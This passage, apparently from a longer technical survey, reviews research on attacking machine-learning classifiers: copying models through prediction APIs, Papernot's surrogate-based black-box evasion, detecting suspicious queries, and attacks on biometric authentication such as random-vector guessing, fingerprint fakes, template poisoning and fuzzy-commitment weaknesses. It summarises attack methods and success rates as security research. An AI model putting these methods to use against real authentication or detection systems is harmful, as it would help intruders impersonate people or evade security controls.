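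At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 108,200 queries would have cost about $11. The researchers doubted that anyone would go to this trouble to save on fees, but the expense would be negligible for someone trying to get past an intrusion detector.

Rounding the scores protected the classifier less than withholding them. In tests on logistic classifiers with several categories, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, which still did far better than one using labels alone. The researchers suspected that random forests, such as the one behind PDFrate, would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any. Alevcan and colleagues trained a surrogate on a forest's outputs in 2026, with the modest results described earlier.

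### A surrogate that need not be accurate

An attacker who wants to evade a classifier doesn't need a copy that matches it 99% of the time. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) relies on this. Miller and colleagues criticized studies including Papernot's work on handwritten digits for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, but the attacker in this paper sees only the labels the classifier returns.

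She starts with a small set of realistic inputs, for example ten images of each digit, and has the target label them. She trains a surrogate network on the results. It is poor at first, but she knows its parameters and can compute its gradients. She uses them to make one new image from each old one:

new image = old image + λ × sign of the gradient

The gradient shows how changing each pixel affects the surrogate's score for the assigned label, and λ sets the size of the step, here a tenth of the range from black to white. The new images follow the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where more labels improve it most. The attacker has the target label these images too, retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats. Finally, she builds altered images that fool the surrogate and sends them to the target.

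The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot and colleagues limited this growth by generating new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, which reduced the total after ten rounds to 3,600 queries.

The researchers tested the method on a network that the company MetaMind had trained for them on handwritten digits, and which was right about 95% of the time. A surrogate that started from 150 images in the standard test collection was right 81% of the time, and one that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad was right 67% of the time. Yet MetaMind's network misclassified 84% of the images altered to fool the first surrogate and 79% of those altered to fool the second. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered images after the researchers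 had queried each classifier 800 times.

These rates are for heavy alterations, in which every pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range, although people could still read the digits. Amazon's classifier also got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. But the attack clearly didn't depend on a faithful copy. In a test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as surrogates with 71%. The attack on PDFrate had also worked with a surrogate that classified the target's own training files badly.

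In one of the study's comparisons, a surrogate with the same layers as the target achieved 76% transfer, while eight other designs achieved between 43% and 66%. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the images, the other designs reached 72% to 80%. Knowing the target's design therefore helped most when the attacker had to keep her changes small.

Knowing the exact parameters sometimes helped less than having a surrogate. The researchers put one network through adversarial training, then attacked it with changes twice as large as the training had covered. A single-step attack using the network's own gradient succeeded 10% of the time, while the same attack using a surrogate's gradient succeeded 39% of the time. Training had flattened the network's gradients around ordinary images, so they no longer pointed in useful directions, but the decision boundary was still nearby and the surrogate's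 gradients pointed toward it. An attacker with the parameters could also train a surrogate. When the training covered changes as large as the attack's, both versions succeeded only about 1% of the time.

### Getting a particular wrong answer

Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. In their 2019 review, Miller and colleagues object that a serious attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer. They tested the same query method, with an 8-layer surrogate, against a 16-layer network that sorts small photographs from the standard CIFAR-100 collection into 100 categories. The altered images transferred in over 80% of attempts when any wrong category would do, and in 56% when the target had to choose the category the attacker had picked.

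A targeted attack is harder, but 56% is still a high rate when there are 99 wrong categories. How much the difference matters depends on the system. A spam filter has only two outputs, so any mistake on a spam message is the one the spammer wants. But someone who wants a face recognition system to identify her as a particular employee needs a targeted attack.

### How many queries, and how fast

Because the number of queries grows with the number of features, Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that copying a deep network for a large problem might take orders of magnitude more queries than Tramèr and colleagues had needed. Papernot and colleagues agree that more features and more complex models increase the number of queries needed. Their traffic-sign images had about four times as many values as their digit images, and they started from 500 or 1,000 traffic-sign images, compared with 100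 or 150 digit images. Doubling a set of 1,000 images six times produces 64,000.

When the service returns scores, though, the number of queries needed may grow only in proportion to the number of parameters, or more slowly. The largest model that Tramèr and colleagues extracted recognized 40 people from photographs of 10,304 pixels each and had 412,160 parameters. They obtained a close but inexact copy with 41,216 queries, which a program can easily send.

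Miller and colleagues also object that the attacker has to finish before the classifier changes. This objection is strong when developers retrain after every new label, but weaker for a typical prediction service. Amazon answered about ten queries a second, so even 108,200 queries sent one after another would take about three hours, which is fast enough if the classifier is retrained every night. After each retraining, the attacker could start from her old surrogate and would probably need fewer queries.

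Both objections apply only if the attacker wants a copy of the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that evasion seems easier than extraction, in theory and in practice. With a good surrogate, McFadden and colleagues' Android attacker needed only a few submissions per app. An operator watching for thousands of queries would not notice her, though a login system that locks after a few failures might stop her.

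### Whether the operator would notice

Miller and colleagues object most strongly that random queries, like many of those Tramèr and colleagues sent, are easy to spot. They add that spreading the queries over many computers wouldn't help, because even ten queries from each one would stand out.

This is convincing about random queries, but an attacker has good reason to avoid them anyway. Papernot and colleagues tried to train a surrogate on random noise, but it didn't learn, probably because noise has little in common with the inputs the target was built for. Their method starts from realistic images and changes them step by step. They also point out that an attacker can distribute her queries among several cooperating users. This hides an unusually large number of ordinary-looking queries, though it does little to hide a query that is odd in itself.

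Miller and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could recognize the queries in Papernot's method. Their detector examines the values inside the classifier's layers, which follow typical patterns for each category. It flags inputs whose values are unusual for the category the classifier chose and too typical of another. Papernot's method changes images step by step, moving them toward the boundary between categories, so later queries should be easier to detect than early ones.

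The test used small photographs in ten categories. The attacker started with 280 images and roughly doubled her queries at each stage, up to 4,480 in the last. The detector processed the queries in batches and raised an alarm if any image in a batch scored above a threshold. In the last two stages, with large enough batches, its AUC was above 0.97, meaning that it gave a random batch of queries a higher score than a random batch of ordinary images more than 97% of the time. By then the surrogate was still not very accurate and attacks built on it had only limited success, so the operator could have caught the attacker before she had a good surrogate.

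The test favored the operator in two ways. The attacker made no attempt to avoid the detector, and all the queries in a batch came from her. If she spreads them over many accounts, the operator has only a few from each to judge, and the detector did best with larger batches. If a busy service handles a million batches a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, someone also has to deal with 10,000 false alarms a day.

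An attacker can also send only real inputs, like the 100 PDFs in Biggio and colleagues' study. Such files don't reveal the attack, so the operator can only look at how many she submits and what she does afterwards. PDFs are easy to collect, but Miller and colleagues point out that in sensitive fields, or where examples are expensive, an outsider may have no realistic way to obtain real inputs.

Making the classifier less predictable has helped only a little. Miller and colleagues describe a defense for support vector machines that adds random noise to the weights, so each query reaches a slightly different classifier. On some data sets, this reduced the success rate of later evasion from 80% to 65%. The noise had to be small enough to keep the classifier accurate, so most of the labels the attacker collected were still correct.

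The operator also has to decide how to answer a suspicious query. If the service refuses or replies "don't know," the attacker learns what the detector catches and can start to copy the detector too, so Miller and colleagues advise against such replies where she might see them. But if the service answers normally, she gets another label for training her surrogate. The service could return a false answer instead, but then every false alarm would give an honest customer a wrong result.

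## Biometric authentication: what is kept secret, and from whom

Miller and colleagues chose biometric authentication as their example of a system whose details an outsider won't know. Prediction services can't avoid giving attackers outputs to learn from, because they sell those outputs to the public, but a company that guards a laboratory with fingerprint readers has no such customers.

### From the sensor to the decision

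Biometric authentication checks a claim of identity. The user says who she is, for example by typing a name or holding up a card, and the system compares her face or finger with data it stored for that person. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) distinguishes this from identification, in which the system compares the new sample with everyone on file. Most systems work in roughly these steps:

1. A sensor, such as a camera, captures a sample.
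2. A check for fakes, often called liveness detection, looks for signs that the sample comes from a living person. Showing the sensor a photograph or an artificial finger is a presentation attack.
3. A feature extractor, nowadays usually a neural network, turns the sample into a list of numbers called a feature vector.
4. At enrollment, the system stores the vector, or something computed from it, as the user's template.
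5. At each later login, the system measures how similar the new vector is to the template.
6. It accepts the user if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same vector, so the threshold has to allow some difference. With a lower threshold, the system rejects fewer legitimate users but accepts more strangers. The share of strangers it accepts is the false match rate. In *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection*, Rathgeb, Kolberg and colleagues (2023) convert this rate into bits, the usual measure of a key's strength, with the formula −log₂(false match rate). A rate of 0.01% gives about 13 bits, the same as a random four-digit PIN.

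Who can learn about each part of a biometric system depends on where that part runs. In its standard on protecting biometric information, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) classifies systems by where they store the template (for example on a server, a user's device or a token such as a card) and where they compare it with the new sample. A phone typically stores the template and does the comparison itself. A door reader may rely on the employer's server or read the template from the employee's card. For a remote identity check, a bank might ask a new customer to film her face and photograph her passport, then compare the two on a server. Products vary, so the table is only a rough guide to who could learn about each part.

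| Part | Phone | Door reader | Remote identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | anyone who buys the phone | anyone who buys the reader | the user, who supplies the camera |
| Check for fakes | the maker, and owners who study their phones | the maker, and buyers who study the reader | the provider, and users if part of it runs in an app |
| Feature extractor | the maker, and owners who can extract it | the maker, and buyers if it runs in the reader | the provider |
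| Template | ideally nobody, if secure hardware holds it | the employer's administrators, or whoever has the card | the provider or the bank |
| Threshold | the maker | the maker, and the employer if it can adjust the setting | the provider, and perhaps the bank |

### Why an outsider might know very little

According to the argument from incentives, an employer that guards a laboratory with biometric readers publishes nothing about how they work, because doing so would gain it no users or revenue and could help an intruder. An outsider therefore knows neither the structure nor the parameters of the classifier. If that is right, a study that gives its attacker both has tested a situation that will hardly ever arise.

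Several features of authentication make the argument stronger than it would be for a spam filter. One is the template. The system accepts a sample x if

similarity(f(x), t) ≥ τ

where f is the feature extractor, t the victim's template and τ the threshold. The spammer who knew her filter's weights knew everything she needed to evade it. An impostor who knows only f can compute the vector for her own face, but she doesn't know which vector she has to approach. Every user has a different template, so the missing information differs for every victim. In their study of signature checking, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, therefore treat access to the victim's own signatures as a separate question from knowledge of the classifier.

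The system also rejects any input that doesn't match an authorized person. Miller and colleagues criticized earlier attack studies for assuming that a classifier must assign every input to a known category. They point out that in authentication, the few authorized people account for a tiny share of possible inputs, and nearly all others should be rejected. An impostor has to submit an input close to one person's template, whereas a spammer's message can fall anywhere on the legitimate side of the boundary.

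Finally, a failed attempt teaches the impostor little. She usually learns only that the system rejected her, which *Exploit the Leak* (2023) treats as the minimum a biometric system can reveal. She may not get many attempts either. If a system has a false match rate of 0.01% and locks after five failures, and the impostor presents five strangers' faces, her chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%

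or about one in 2,000.

This protection is weaker when a door's reader identifies people by face alone. If it compares each face with those of 500 employees, a stranger has 500 chances to match someone. At the same false match rate, and if the comparisons are independent, a stranger gets in on about 5% of first attempts.

### Buying the same system

Operators rarely build their own readers. They buy them from makers who want to sell to as many customers as possible, and an attacker can be one of those customers. Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, call full knowledge of the system a reasonable assumption because an attacker can legally download an academic system or buy a commercial one. They also argue that the attacker wouldn't have to reverse-engineer the whole product, because the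 feature extractor looks so different from the surrounding code that it is easy to find.

This objection is strong for phones and for door readers that process the image themselves, since the buyer receives the network along with the device, just as Chrome's users receive its phishing filter. It is much weaker for remote identity checks, because a customer of such a service can only send it pictures, which is black-box access. Even someone who buys the same door reader that an employer uses doesn't get everything, because the employer may have changed the threshold and the reader is sold without the employees' templates.

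The attacker might not need to buy anything if the maker started from a published network. Keller and colleagues built their test systems from FaceNet, LightCNN and Dlib, three face-recognition networks that anyone can download and that scored well in a public benchmark. A small company might reasonably do the same instead of collecting millions of faces to train its own network, but it isn't clear how many makers of commercial products do.

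An attacker can learn from a phone she has bought without extracting the classifier's parameters. She can enroll her own finger, make a fake of it, and see whether the phone accepts the fake. A lockout only delays her, since she can unlock the phone with her PIN and try again. These tests don't reveal any victim's template, but they show her what kind of fake passes the check, and the same kind is likely to work on every phone of that model.

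### A secret template and a visible face

The template may be secret, but other people can still see and photograph the face it describes. An impostor with a good photograph of the victim doesn't have to work out which feature vector would match the template, because the system computes it from the fake. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) accepts that it is often impossible to stop an attacker from obtaining a user's biometric data, so the system has to stop her from presenting a copy. Security then depends mostly on the check for fakes, and much less on the secrecy of the feature extractor.

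The limit on attempts also has a gap, because it applies to someone at the sensor but not to someone who has stolen the stored templates and can test guesses on her own computer. How the system protects its templates determines what she can do with them.

Companies protect passwords by storing only a hash of each one, and Google hashed the features of Chrome's phishing filter in the same way. This doesn't work directly for faces because even a tiny change in the input gives a completely different hash. Fuzzy commitment, the method that Keller and colleagues studied, corrects small differences in the input before hashing. Suppose a user's face gives the six bits 101 110. The system picks a random code word made of two groups of three identical bits, say 111 000. It compares the two strings position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and stores the result, 010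 110, with a hash of the code word. It discards the face bits and the code word.

At the next login, the light is different and the face gives 100 110. The system compares this with the stored string and gets 110 000. The first group should contain three identical bits, so the system corrects 110 to 111. The result, 111 000, has the right hash, and the user gets in. A stranger whose bits are 010 011 gets 000 101, which the system corrects to 000 111, and the hash doesn't match. Real systems use longer strings and better codes. Keller and colleagues used 128 bits.

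This design seems to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method can be public and the random code word serves as the key. But a thief who has the stored string can try other people's faces, with no limit on attempts, until one produces the right hash. If one stranger in a thousand matches, and everyone is equally easy to match, 5,449 faces should open 99.6% of accounts. Keller and colleagues tried that many and opened 289 of 300, or 96%. Some users matched far more of the faces than others, so the average false match rate overstates the security of people with common-looking faces.

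Keeping the feature extractor secret gives some protection here. To check a guess against the stolen strings, the thief has to turn each face into the same kind of bits that the system uses, and she can't do that without the extractor. With it, she can test thousands of guesses on her own computer instead of a handful at the door. She doesn't necessarily need the extractor's parameters, since a working copy of the product that outputs the bits would be enough.

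An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" can still learn a great deal about the stored template if the system doesn't limit attempts. Rathgeb and colleagues describe how an attacker who has found one string of bits that the system accepts could recover the template. The attacker alters the string until the system only just rejects it, then flips one bit at a time. If a flip makes the system accept the string again, the new value matches the template; otherwise, the old value did. This requires sending bits directly to the comparison step, which someone with access only to the sensor at a door can't do.

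Knowledge of the system can still help an ordinary impostor. A presentation published by NIST (2014), the U.S. standards institute, treats the false match rate as the success rate of an attacker who knows nothing. An informed attacker does at least as well, and may do better if she knows something about the users or can use the system's parameters to construct a sample.

### What outsiders find in published systems

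Some designers of biometric systems publish their designs, partly so that other researchers can find their mistakes. *Comments on a recently proposed Privacy Preserving Lightweight Biometric Authentication System* (2019) reports that outside readers of a published scheme for small connected devices could defeat its authentication and compromise its users' privacy. The paper recommends assuming that any new security system is unsafe until there is evidence to the contrary.

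*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on two methods for removing signs of gender from face templates. The researchers compared each protected template with those of people whose gender they knew and looked at the closest matches. For one of the methods, they inferred the right gender about 89% of the time on average. That method had seemed to work because ordinary classifiers often did little better than guessing on its templates.

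They chose these two methods partly because both were publicly available. Some other methods weren't tested because their developers couldn't supply the code, models or templates. The attack required only a working copy of the method and a small collection of faces, with no knowledge of how the method worked inside. If the developers of the two tested methods had released them as closed products, a buyer could still have carried out the attack, but researchers might have been slower to notice the weakness.

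*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes secrecy as the main protection from secrecy as one measure among many. It considers the first risky because it can give operators a false sense of security, and adds that secrecy tends to weaken designs over time. But it doesn't call for publishing every detail. An employer could choose a biometric reader whose design outsiders have examined and still keep its own settings and templates secret.

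This argument is about what makers ought to do, so it doesn't show that attackers know the systems of makers who don't publish. It does weaken the claim that there is "zero incentive" to publish. An employer may have no incentive, but a maker may want the criticism, or want to convince buyers that its product can withstand it.

### The attackers in the ISO standards

Official evaluators must decide how much an attacker knows before they can test anything. For template protection, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 30136, whose first edition came out in March 2018 (ISO, 2018). That edition is still in force, but ISO is drafting a revision with a new title, so the definitions may change.

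The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 30136 has separate clauses for naive, collision and general attacker models. The table follows the descriptions by Rathgeb and colleagues and by Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*.

| Model | What the attacker knows | What else she has |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | nothing about how the scheme works | no large collection of biometric data |
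| Collision | not specified in these descriptions | a large collection, and a system that produces similar protected templates |
| General | the whole algorithm, but not the secret keys | possibly some protected templates |
| Full disclosure | the whole algorithm and the secret keys | the same as in the general model |

Rathgeb and colleagues present full disclosure as a separate model, while Gomez-Barrero lists it as a variant of the general model. She also gives the naive attacker stored templates and black-box access to the system, which is more than the term "naive" suggests.

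The outsider Miller and colleagues had in mind resembles the naive attacker. Someone who buys the same product and takes it apart is closer to the general model, and an insider who can also read the keys fits full disclosure. According to Rathgeb and colleagues, researchers commonly test template protection under the general model, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, so they assume the attacker has the knowledge of the system that Miller and colleagues thought an outsider would lack.

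Two recent schemes assume that the attacker knows more. *BioDeepHash* (2024) gives its attacker the stored templates and the structure and parameters of the neural network, and justifies this as the worst case that could occur in practice. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) likewise treats the architectures and trained parameters of its classifiers as public, but notes that stolen records would not include the tables that the scheme uses to rearrange the classifiers' labels. "Full disclosure" can therefore mean slightly different things in different studies, and the strength of a security claim made under it depends on what the attacker is assumed to have.

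The ISO models cover what happens to protected templates, especially after a theft, and are not estimates of how many attackers have this knowledge. A pessimistic assumption makes sense for templates because people can't change their faces after a leak, and stolen records may circulate for decades, by which time somebody may well have reverse-engineered the product.

### Knowledge as a cost

Under Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products, evaluators rate how difficult an attack would be. They treat the knowledge of the product that an attack requires as one part of its difficulty, rather than deciding at the start whether the attacker has that knowledge.

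The current evaluation manual is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 18045:2022. Common Criteria (2025) maintains a list of corrections to it. The manual provides for five levels of vulnerability analysis. The way evaluators score an attack is easiest to see in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a supplement for one class of products. It rates an attack on factors that include:

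- the time it takes;
- the attacker's expertise;
- her knowledge of the product;
- her access to the product;
- the equipment she needs.

Evaluators give an attack points for each factor and add them up, and a higher total means a more difficult attack. An attack that requires confidential design files scores higher on knowledge than one that works from public documents. Secrecy about the design therefore counts in the product's favor, but a secret design that is otherwise easy to attack may still get a low total.

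The smartcard supplement gives each attack two scores, one for finding it and one for carrying it out, and adds them. The person who discovers an attack may need confidential information, months of work and an expensive laboratory, while later attackers may need only the script she posted online. Keeping a biometric reader's design secret therefore mostly hinders the first attacker. The supplement isn't specific to biometrics, so it doesn't directly measure the value of a face recognition network's parameters.

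Evaluators can also check whether a secret is kept. The 2022 manual describes visits to the maker's premises, where evaluators examine who can read the source code, whether the maker logs access, what confidentiality agreements employees have signed, whether development is separate from production and testing, and, in one sample entry, whether the fence is high enough. These checks address the insiders whom Miller and colleagues excluded from their argument.

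To obtain a certificate, the maker has to disclose details of its system that it hides from everyone else, but only to a few evaluators, who must protect them. ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a European version of the smartcard guidance. The February 2025 revision clarified the rules for access to some of the most sensitive information, which ENISA calls "Critical+."

### How long the secrets last

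The secrets in a biometric system protect it against different people and for different lengths of time.

| Secret | Whom it hinders | Who can get around it | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | remote strangers, and thieves who have templates but no copy of the product | insiders, and owners of a device that contains it | until someone extracts or leaks it |
| Check for fakes | people who can't test their fakes | owners of the same product | until someone finds a fake that works |
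| Random secrets that protect templates | thieves who get the templates without them | insiders who can read both | until they leak, after which the operator can replace them |
| The user's face or fingerprint | people who have no usable copy of it | anyone with a good photograph or print | for a face, hardly at all |

A leaked feature extractor is probably harder to replace than Chrome's phishing filter, which Google retrained every day. A new network turns the same face into a different vector, so the old templates no longer match. The operator then has to re-enroll everyone, unless it kept their original pictures, which would itself be a risk. Makers therefore have a reason to keep the same network for a long time, so an attacker who has extracted it can use it for longer.

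Templates are easier to replace. According to Rathgeb and colleagues, the ISO standard on protecting biometric information requires that an operator be able to cancel a template and issue a new one from the same finger or face, without asking the user to enroll again. The operator does this by changing the random secret, and the stolen template stops working. The standard also requires that nobody be able to reconstruct the original face or finger from a protected template.

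If an attacker can reconstruct the biometric from a stolen template, issuing a new template no longer helps. Keller and colleagues reconstructed faces from protected templates, and a commercial service that had not created the templates accepted many of the reconstructions as the original person. A bank can replace a stolen key with an unrelated one, but a new fingerprint template must still match the same finger, so it will also match a good copy of that finger. The user can switch to a different finger, but only nine times.

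## Attacks on biometric systems by people who do not know them

Even if a company keeps every detail of its biometric system secret, as Miller and colleagues expected, an impostor can submit inputs and see whether the system accepts them. Four experiments published between 2018 and 2024 measured how well this works, and tests from 2025 and 2026 applied similar attacks to commercial products.

### Guessing with random numbers

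Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, tested biometric systems against an attacker who guesses. They built 16 systems by combining four kinds of data (faces, voices, gaits and touchscreen swipes) with four types of classifier. Each user had a separate classifier that distinguished their samples from other people's and answered only "accept" or "reject."

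The attacker submitted feature vectors filled with random numbers. She knew the victim's username, how many numbers a vector contained, and the range of each number. She didn't know what type of classifier she faced, what the victim looked or sounded like, or even whether the system checked faces or voices.

The attack worked best against a random forest for faces. On average, this system wrongly accepted 3% of other people's pictures (its false positive rate, called the false match rate in the previous section) and 78% of the random vectors. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An impostor would therefore need about 1/0.03 ≈ 33 attempts with other people's pictures, but only about 1/0.78 ≈ 1.3 with random vectors. Both calculations apply the average rate to every user, although some users were easier to impersonate than others.

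### The acceptance region

A classifier's acceptance region is the set of all vectors it accepts. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker picks each feature value uniformly at random, her chance of success equals the fraction of the feature space that the region occupies.

Zhao and colleagues use an example with a single feature to explain the problem. All of the victim's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, so the classifier puts its boundary at 0.5. It makes no mistakes on real people, so its false positive rate is zero, but it accepts half of all random numbers.

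As the number of features grows, the victim's own samples fill a smaller share of the feature space. If they cover half the range of each of ten features, they lie within (1/2)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the space. The face vectors had 512 features, and the researchers estimated that a user's samples covered about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the space on average. If the acceptance region fitted those samples tightly, a random vector would almost never be accepted.

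But training penalizes a classifier only for mistakes on the training examples. Almost all of the space contains no examples, so the classifier can accept or reject vectors there without penalty. The random forest accepted most of them. Its false positive rate did not reveal this, because the researchers measured it with other people's faces, which lie in a different tiny part of the space.

The other types of classifier accepted different shares of the empty space. With the same faces, a neural network accepted 10% of random vectors, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary accepted 1%. In nine of the 16 systems, random vectors were accepted more often than other people's samples. Some users were also far more vulnerable than the average. A random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random vectors on average, but nearly all of them for one user.

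A developer who knows about the flaw can easily fix it. Zhao and colleagues added random vectors to the training data as examples to reject, choosing them to suit each user. The random forest for faces then accepted almost no random vectors, and its false positive rate stayed at 3%. In 14 of the 16 systems, random vectors were accepted less often than other people's samples.

Systems that measure the similarity between a new vector and a stored template, like those in the previous section, may not have this flaw. In a test on artificial data, such a system accepted almost no random vectors, although it made more mistakes on ordinary users. The 78% therefore shows a risk in one way of building a biometric system, and doesn't predict how a typical face reader would perform.

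### Becoming any user who will do

In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication* (Garcia, Choi and colleagues, 2018), the attacker had her own account. The researchers built face recognition systems for 50 people on top of FaceNet, a published network. The attacker knew 15 of the usernames but had no pictures of those users, and she learned only whether each login succeeded.

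Using only random images, 93% of impostors got into one version of the system after about a dozen attempts. But the successful logins were concentrated on a single user, whose acceptance region probably covered much of the empty space. When the researchers trained the system to recognize random images as a separate category, the attack stopped working completely.

In the main attack, the attacker first submits distorted pictures of herself to her own account and notes which ones the system accepts. She trains a surrogate model on the results, uses it to choose further changes to her picture, and then tries to log in as other people with the altered picture. The researchers strengthened one version of the system by training it on both random images and computer-generated fakes, but 93% of impostors still got in, after about 112 queries on average. The same defense worked much better with a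 support vector machine, where at most 20% got in.

In these percentages, an impostor counts as successful if she could log in as any of the 15 users she knew by name, and the researchers acknowledge that she couldn't choose which one. That may be enough for someone who only wants to hide her identity, but not for someone who wants to get into a particular person's bank account. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 15 impostors, in which case 93% means 14 of them.

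The attacker also had some help from the target's design, because the program that generated her altered faces was derived from FaceNet. Garcia and colleagues concede that this may weaken their claim that she knew nothing about the system. They therefore repeated the attack on Face++, a commercial face recognition service, after enrolling the same 50 people. Random images failed there, but 60% of impostors succeeded with the main attack, after about 155 queries on average. An attempt counted as successful if Face++ ranked the claimed user as the best match among the 50 people. This is easier than passing a strict similarity threshold, because every face has a best match.

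### Fakes made for a different detector

Neither of these attacks had to get past a sensor. In *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach*, Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2024) made physical fakes, presented them to a real fingerprint scanner, and ran the scans through eight programs from the 2019 and 2021 editions of LivDet, a competition for detecting fake fingerprints. Four only looked for signs of a fake, and the other four also checked whether the print matched the user.

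The attacker did not know how these programs worked, so she used a surrogate. It was a copy of the detector that had won the 2015 competition, which anyone could build from a published network. The researchers took images of 248 fakes that this surrogate had detected and altered them to make it classify as many as possible as real. They made new physical fakes from the successful images and presented each one ten times, counting every presentation as a separate attempt.

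In the worst case, 93.09% of attempts got past the check for fakes and 37.09% also matched the victim. Fewer attempts did both because the attacker has to change the image enough to fool the detector while keeping the fine details that identify the victim, which makes a fingerprint harder to alter than spam. This result came from a 2021 program trained on fakes made of the same material, and results for the other programs varied a lot.

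The researchers had less success against the system they knew, where their best type of fake got past both the detector and the matcher in only 2.82% of single attempts. This shows that keeping a detector secret doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool than a published one. It isn't a fair test of how much knowing a system helps an attacker, because the known system used a different matcher and the researchers started only with fakes that its detector could recognize.

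Making the detectors stricter would not have solved the problem. Many of the fakes scored as high as real fingers, so a threshold that excluded them would also have locked out legitimate users. However, the attacker first needed a good copy of the victim's fingerprint.

### Knowing the network but not the template

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) comes closest to measuring how much it helps to keep a face recognition network secret. It tests the same attack with and without knowledge of the network. In both cases the attacker has a photograph of the victim but doesn't know the stored template.

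The attack exploits the way some systems update their templates. People age, grow beards and change their glasses, so a system may add a new sample to the template after a successful login. Lovisotto and colleagues cite Apple's Face ID as an example. Their attacker submits a series of disguised pictures of herself, each looking a little less like the victim and more like her own face. If the system accepts them, the template gradually moves toward her face, and eventually she can log in without a disguise. The victim can usually still log in and may notice nothing.

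The researchers simulated this with 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims from a public collection of photographs. They drew patterned glasses on the attackers' pictures by computer, without making real glasses or attacking a phone. An attack counted as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

An attacker who knew the network succeeded within ten attempts in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the system. When the attacker had to use a different network as a surrogate, the rate fell to between 5% and 30%. Across the four networks and three types of classifier compared, the average success rate fell from about 90% to about 15%. Keeping the network secret therefore prevented most of the attacks, but a success rate of about 15% is still far higher than a face lock should allow.

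Knowing the network's design without its parameters gave attackers no clear advantage. Two of the networks had the same design but different training photographs. Attacks prepared on the first succeeded against the second 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% in the other direction. Attacks prepared on a network with a different design did slightly better against the second network, at 23% to 30%.

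The 15% overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the attacker decided how far to change each picture using a rule of thumb that the researchers had fitted on the target system itself. She didn't need the parameters for this, but she did need somewhere to practice, such as a phone of the same model, to avoid using up attempts on the victim's device.

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a way to detect the attack. Successive disguised pictures move the template in the same direction, while a user's own new pictures usually move it in more varied directions. By the second picture, their detector had caught over 99% of attacks, at a setting where it also flagged around 7% of legitimate updates. They didn't test it against an attacker who tries to vary the direction.

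### Sensors and attempt limits

The random vectors that fooled Zhao and colleagues' systems would not work on an ordinary door reader, which accepts only images from its own camera. An attacker can submit vectors directly if the user's phone computes them and sends them to a server. A developer might design a system this way to save data or avoid uploading pictures. With other designs, the attacker has to break into the device or find a badly configured service.

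Zhao and colleagues also tried images made of random pixels, which the system turned into vectors. The face random forest accepted only 2% of these, compared with 78% of random vectors. The other three face classifiers accepted between 9% and 12%. For two of them, this was higher than their false positive rate, and for the third it was about the same. But the researchers skipped the usual step of finding and aligning a face in each image. Because these images contained no face, a real product might reject them at that step, before they reached the classifier.

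Limits on failed attempts also affect the four attacks very differently. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Face ID asked for a PIN after five failures. The table shows what a similar limit might do to each attack.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Likely effect of a limit of five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | a way to send vectors past the sensor | almost none against the face random forest; stops about 95% of attacks on the best support vector machine for faces |
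| Altered pictures of the attacker | an account and a way to submit images | makes the attack much slower, especially if the limit covers all accounts together |
| Physical fingerprint fakes | the scanner and a copy of the victim's print | little in the worst case, where over a third of single attempts succeed |
| Gradual change of the template | repeated access to the victim's device | little if she knows the network, because the system accepts most of her pictures |

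The first row assumes independent attempts and equally vulnerable users. If each attempt has a 78% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time if each has a 1% chance. In the second row, the attacker makes many of her queries under her own name and spreads her other guesses over 15 people, so a limit on each account hinders her less than the total of about 112 queries suggests. In the last row, the system accepted at least 79% of the pictures the attacker chose using the rule of thumb.

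### Amazon's face recognition service

None of the four main experiments establishes how a current commercial product would perform. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells to other companies. Their attacker had no picture of the enrolled victim and knew nothing about the network, its training data or its threshold. She could submit pictures and see the confidence score Rekognition gave each one as a match for the victim.

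With 100 such queries per victim, she produced a picture that Rekognition accepted as the victim 92.8% of the time at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The best earlier attack with 100 queries succeeded 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90 and almost never at 99.

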